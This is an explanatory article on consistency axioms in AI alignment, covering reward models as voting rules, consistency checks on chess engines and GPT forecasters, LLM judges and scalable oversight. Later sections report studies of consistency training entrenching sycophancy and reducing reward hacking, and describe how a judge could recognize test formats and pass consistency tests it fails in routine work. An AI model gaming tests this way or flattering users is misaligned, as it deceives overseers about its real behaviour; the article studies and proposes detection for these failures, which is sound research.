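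In practice, developers approach the solution by training the policy against its own earlier answers. Huang and colleagues prove that, in their version, the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium as training continues. A developer would normally deploy one of the last policies instead, which the proof doesn't cover. In their tests on difficult prompts, the hybrid model with this kind of training won 46.8% of comparisons, against 40.9% for a Bradley–Terry model with an older self-play method. Since both the preference model and the training method differ, the results don't show how much of the difference comes from representing cycles.

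Nash learning does not assume that preferences are transitive, but it does require accurate preference probabilities. When a judge reads two answers together, its order bias can distort those probabilities. The method also averages preferences across annotators, so an answer that 51% of them prefer to every alternative wins outright, however much the other 49% dislike it.

### Reward models as voting rules

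When annotators have different but consistent rankings, as in Condorcet's example, the inconsistency arises only when the developer pools their labels. The reward model then acts as a voting rule, and voting theory has its own axioms. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) recalls the result that a Bradley–Terry model follows the *Borda count* rule if it can give any score to any answer and every pair appears equally often. This rule ranks answers by the sum of their shares of wins against each of the others.

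Suppose three of five annotators rank the answers ABC and the other two rank them BCA. A majority puts A first, and A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes. But B beats C with 100%, so adding up each answer's vote shares gives Borda counts of 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. The fitted model scores B about 0.3 points above A. That result is defensible, because B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of two people. But a developer would be mistaken to assume that the reward model's scores match the majority's preference.

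Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found a more basic failure in reward models that are linear, meaning that they multiply each feature of an answer by a fixed weight and add the results. The paper tests two axioms:

- *Pareto optimality* requires that if every annotator prefers one answer to another, the reward model does too.
- *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if the majority preferences form a ranking that the model can represent, the model returns that ranking.

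Fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of similar losses, can violate both.

A simplified version of the proof shows how a reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. Answer A has 2 units of humor and 1 of clarity, B has 1 of each, and C has neither. For 60% of annotators, a unit of humor is worth 1 point and a unit of clarity 5, so they rank the answers A, B, C from best to worst. For the other 40%, a unit of humor is worth −5 and a unit of clarity 1, so they rank them C, B, A.

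Annotators split 60 to 40 on every pair, and the best fit spaces the answers' rewards evenly, 0.27 apart. A and B differ only in humor, so a unit of humor must be worth 0.27. B and C differ by one unit of each feature and are also 0.27 apart, so clarity must be worth nothing, although every annotator values it. Suppose we add a near-twin of each answer, which barely changes the fit, and C's twin is very slightly clearer and less humorous than C. All the annotators prefer the twin, but the reward model scores C higher.

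As Rawat points out, the two answers in the original proof also differ by a vanishing amount. The reward model's error on that pair is therefore tiny, but ignoring a quality that everyone values could cause larger errors elsewhere. Real reward models are more flexible than this, since training usually adjusts the whole network. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) cites a later proof that some richer reward functions fail too, although Pareto optimality holds when the comparisons cover the features evenly. The paper also presents a method for finding a linear reward that violates the axioms less often. On real labels from individual annotators, this method produced 16% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

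Xiao and colleagues think RLHF works so well, despite failing such basic axioms, because developers usually pay for only one label per comparison. If exactly one labeler judges each pair of answers and the reward model can give any score to any answer, an answer's Borda count is its number of wins. An answer that beats all the others has the most wins, so it gets the highest score. If the labels form a complete ranking, the model recovers it.

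The two theorems are compatible because Ge and colleagues restrict the reward model, while Xiao and colleagues restrict the data. But with one label per pair, the "majority" in the second theorem is a single person. In the example with five annotators, suppose each pair goes to one annotator chosen at random. Even though the model fits the labels correctly every time, A, the answer most annotators rank first, wins both of its comparisons and gets the highest score only 36% of the time. B comes first 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle and all three answers score the same.

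Xiao and colleagues propose collecting several labels per pair and training only on the majority verdict. If every annotator gives a complete ranking and the reward model is unrestricted, this method satisfies both of Ge's axioms and puts A first. But a 60% majority then counts as much as a unanimous one, so the model loses the information that made B look like a good compromise. Ge and colleagues prove that, for a linear reward model, any rule based only on majority verdicts must sometimes overrule a unanimous preference.

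Xiao and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot should always give the majority's favorite answer. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% another, they suggest that the chatbot give the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. A Bradley–Terry model can supply the right proportions when its assumptions hold, but Xiao and colleagues show that standard RLHF does not guarantee fair treatment of different groups when preferences are circular.

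## Using consistency tests where answers cannot be checked

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a model to read hundreds of pages of records and work out which laws a company has broken. A supervisor who hasn't studied the records can't tell whether the model's answer is right.

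Axiom tests are attractive when a supervisor can't check a model's answers, because the supervisor only has to recognize a contradiction. If the model reports a violation when a company's contracts come before its emails in the input, but not when the emails come first, the supervisor knows that a lawyer should review the case.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Consistency tests use questions whose correct answers must be related in a known way, even if nobody knows the answers. For example, to be consistent, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Software testers have used this idea since the 1990s for programs whose correct output is hard to know. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) first set it out as a general method for testing AI systems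 that outperform people.

The researchers began with chess, where computers already play far better than people. They tested the engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates a position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), by changing positions in ways that should leave the rating almost the same.

| Change | Positions | Rating moves by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
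| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Exchange the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but serious. In one position from a master-level game, playing the engine's recommended move cut its estimate of its winning chances from 68% to 0%. Letting the engine search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Searching for contradictions with a genetic algorithm uncovered up to nine times as many severe ones as random sampling did. Testing random items can therefore produce a low failure rate while missing failures that a deliberate search would find.

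Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by GPT-4, which is now long out of date. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2. GPT-4 had strong violations on 10.9% of pairs of a question and its opposite, 12.5% of sets of paraphrases, and 16.0% of series that can move in only one direction, such as sports records. The rate was 58.8% for Bayes' rule, under which P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A).

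The researchers suggest that complex checks like Bayes' rule may keep exposing failures as models improve. But the high failure rate is partly due to the scoring. The score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of only 0.04 reaches the threshold. If all four probabilities should be 40%, raising one of them to just over 50% counts as a strong violation. For a question and its opposite, the sum of the two probabilities must be off by 20 points to count as one.

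In the legal test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and the researchers then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail at first but granted it after the record was made worse. Fluri and colleagues think the rate was low because each record had only a few features, which made a simple rule easy to apply. They point out that such a rule can be mostly consistent without being legally correct.

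### Consistency and accuracy in forecasting

Forecasting is useful for studying scalable oversight because the answers eventually become known. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) runs ten logical checks and measures each violation by the profit it would guarantee a trader. If a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

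The researchers then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. The table shows the correlations and, for comparison, includes errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Measure | Correlation with forecasting error, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A question and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
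| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU errors | 0.55 | 0.38 |

By this measure, the ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than a general knowledge test. A second measure of the same violations predicted it better, at 0.85 and 0.66. The large differences between checks matter more for oversight. Someone who used only the simplest check on the news questions would have favored the worse forecasters, and could not have known it without the outcomes.

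Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o mini several logically related questions and adjusted its forecasts to satisfy a chosen consistency check. The forecasts became more consistent on that check, but not reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite. Strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on paraphrases rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions. That rise could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a general improvement in consistency.

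Training for accuracy may improve consistency more reliably than the reverse. Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced consistency violations on Paleka's benchmark, although the training did not target them.

### Rubrics, panels and debates

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reduced pair instability by 16.1% by using one fixed rubric per question. It also tested panels of three models and a debate system called ChatEval, in which several copies of one model play roles such as critic and scientist and discuss the answers before reaching a verdict. The table shows pair instability, where lower is better. Each panel's starting figure is its best member's score.

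| Method | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of strong models | 0.072 to 0.067 | 0.250 to 0.245 |
| Panel of weaker models | 0.133 to 0.116 | 0.415 to 0.400 |
| Debate, Qwen3-4B | 0.129 to 0.334 | 0.386 to 0.651 |
| Debate, Qwen3-30B | 0.180 to 0.261 | 0.649 to 0.518 |

Panels helped slightly, mostly on easy pairs. Debate made the verdicts much less stable in three of the four cases. The exception is doubtful because Qwen3-30B scored 0.413 on the hard set in the main experiment, well below both figures in the table. Using fewer rounds, different roles or simultaneous statements did not fix the instability.

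Other changes helped more. Of six models that developers had fine-tuned as judges, five were 21% to 35% more stable than their base models on the hard set, while the sixth was 10% less stable. Asking for an explanation before the verdict also helped most judges, although some of the strongest did as well or better without one on hard pairs.

The poor results for ChatEval are not evidence against debate as an oversight method, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The agents in SAGE's test did not have to defend opposite answers, and the test measured how stable their verdicts were, not whether a weaker judge found the truth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes experiments that compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Judges were more accurate with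 debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

### Training on the axioms

If a developer can measure incoherence without labels, the same measurement can become part of a model's training. Andrews proposes generating artificial choice problems, collecting the model's responses and penalizing any violation. He describes three penalties:

- For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. In the election example it is 10 cents.
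- For purchases under a budget, the penalty is 1 − CCEI, the share by which budgets must shrink before the violations vanish.
- For investments whose payoff depends on an uncertain event, a similar index tests whether one set of beliefs and one utility function could explain all the choices.

A developer would multiply the penalty by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary training loss. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for this kind of training and explains that, without the ordinary loss, a model could become perfectly consistent in a trivial way, such as by giving the same answer to every question. Andrews also warns that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible beliefs and goals. His paper is a proposal with no training experiment, so it doesn't show whether accuracy would rise with coherence.

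Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, build GARP into the training data instead of using a penalty. They object that a penalty needs a tuned weight, could disturb the optimizer and relies on the CCEI, which other researchers have found unreliable for measuring individuals. They simulated 50,000 shoppers by drawing random purchases and keeping only those consistent with GARP given the shopper's earlier purchases. They then fine-tuned Chronos-2, a time-series forecasting model, on these histories.

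The test used 154 real people who had each made 50 investment choices among three assets. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP. Given a person's first 35 choices, the fine-tuned model predicted the next one with 31% less error than the original model, and the next 5, 10 or 15 with 17% to 18% less. When predicting ten choices ahead, it did better than the original for 121 people and worse for 33.

Accuracy clearly rose, but the experiment does not show that coherence caused the improvement. Aguiar and Kashaev do not report whether the model's own forecasts satisfied GARP more often after training. Their artificial shoppers had the same budget of 100 as the real people and always spent all of it, so the model may have improved mainly by learning how prices limit quantities. A useful control would be a model trained on random purchases that use up the same budgets but violate GARP. In addition, Chronos-2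 predicts other people's choices, which is a different task from judging answers.

### Choosing labels for their coherence

The closest test on preference labels is a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced. It searches for a set of labels that scores well on

α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

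where α is a weight. Mutual predictability is high when a pretrained model can guess each label from all the others, which suggests that the labels follow one concept. For preferences, the only contradiction that counts is labeling A better than B and also B better than A. The developer then trains the model on the labels it has found.

Models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained on correct labels on questions about common misconceptions and on grade-school mathematics. They beat models trained on crowdworkers' labels on helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers also trained a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding.

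These are the best results for coherence as a training target, but the axiom accounts for little of the accuracy. A rule against contradictory labels allows either answer to win each pair, so it permits 2^100 sets of labels for 100 separate pairs. The accuracy must come from the concept of a better answer that the model acquired in pretraining. Wen and colleagues confirmed this by testing a preference that no model could predict, for poems that mention the sun, and found that their method did no better than chance.

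*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats coherence as a way of favoring behavior that has a short description. It proves that, among methods of this kind, using a pretrained model to define description length is optimal in a worst-case, long-run sense. This is a reason to use coherence when labels are scarce, but the most coherent concept may not be the one the developer wants.

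### Errors that never contradict each other

Consistent labels can still often be wrong. In one of Wen's experiments, five annotators read pairs of blog posts and guessed which one a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate, when random guessing would give 50%.

Resolving contradictions cannot remove such errors, which made up most of Llama 3.3 70B's mistakes on JudgeBench. Finding them requires evidence from outside the judge, most simply a set of questions with known answers mixed in with the rest. If the judge gets 80 of 100 right, its accuracy on similar questions is probably between 72% and 88%. But questions with known answers tend to be easier than the ones that need oversight.

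Experts can sometimes help even when they don't know the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes asking them to name an option that is definitely wrong. If a question has four options and the expert is equally likely to name any of the three wrong ones, a model that answers incorrectly will pick the option the expert named a third of the time. So if the model picks the named option on 10% of questions, its error rate is about 30%.

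Other models can provide a cheaper check on a judge's answers. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) uses disagreement between judges to rule out claims about their accuracy. If two judges disagree on 30% of yes-or-no questions, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so they cannot both be more than 85% accurate. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on MMLU, a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger model. On TriviaQA, where models must recall facts without a list of options, stronger models detected errors better. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models from different companies share many of their errors.

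### Coherence through a simple wrong rule

A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of Paleka's checks, including those on opposites and paraphrases. A judge that calls every pair a tie passes tests of order symmetry and transitivity. An ordinary test would expose both quickly, but training that rewards coherence could push a model towards subtler rules that are consistent but inaccurate, such as preferring longer answers.

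Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this risk for methods that draw answers from a model without labels on the task. They gave statements that differed in both truth and political leaning to Llama 3.1 8B. Most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about truth. Adding labels from an easier task or combining several predictors helped only partly, and no method did well on all the tests.

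Consistency training can also strengthen a model's existing faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) gave open models one of four faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, fell in 63% of runs. Sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, fell in only 25%. One method cut reward hacking by 55 percentage points on average and raised sycophancy by 19 points.

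Their explanation is that reward hacking took many unstable forms, while sycophantic answers followed a steady pattern that the training reinforced. A control experiment supports part of this. Training the models on their own ordinary answers, without selecting for consistency, also reduced reward hacking but left sycophancy almost unchanged. The danger may be smaller for finished chatbots, because in the Llama comparison sycophancy rose by 20 points in base models but hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions.

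A developer who trains a model for coherence should retest it with axioms left out of the training and with edits whose effect on the correct verdict is known. For example, changing one number in a correct proof so that the proof fails should reverse the model's verdict. A judge that relies on length or political leaning will usually miss the change.

### Tests that a model can recognize

Running each comparison in a fresh context prevents a model from copying its earlier verdicts. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* treats the ability to rewind a model to an earlier state as a special advantage of supervising AI, since nobody can rewind a human expert.

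Even with rewinding, a model can follow a rule that it uses only on tests. Suppose a judge recognizes the format of a consistency test and always picks the answer that comes first alphabetically. It will pass order symmetry, transitivity and IIA without remembering anything, but its score will not measure how it judges ordinary work. The studies above did not test for this, so we don't know how often it happens.

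To check whether a judge is more consistent when it recognizes a test, a supervisor can take pairs of answers from its ordinary work and send them back in reverse order, in the same format and mixed with other routine requests. The supervisor then presents similar pairs in an obvious test format. If the judge contradicts itself on 10% of the routine pairs but only 2% of the obvious ones, it may be recognizing the test. If the rates are similar, the judge could still be applying the same faulty rule everywhere, so the supervisor should also edit some of the routine answers in ways that ought to reverse the verdict.
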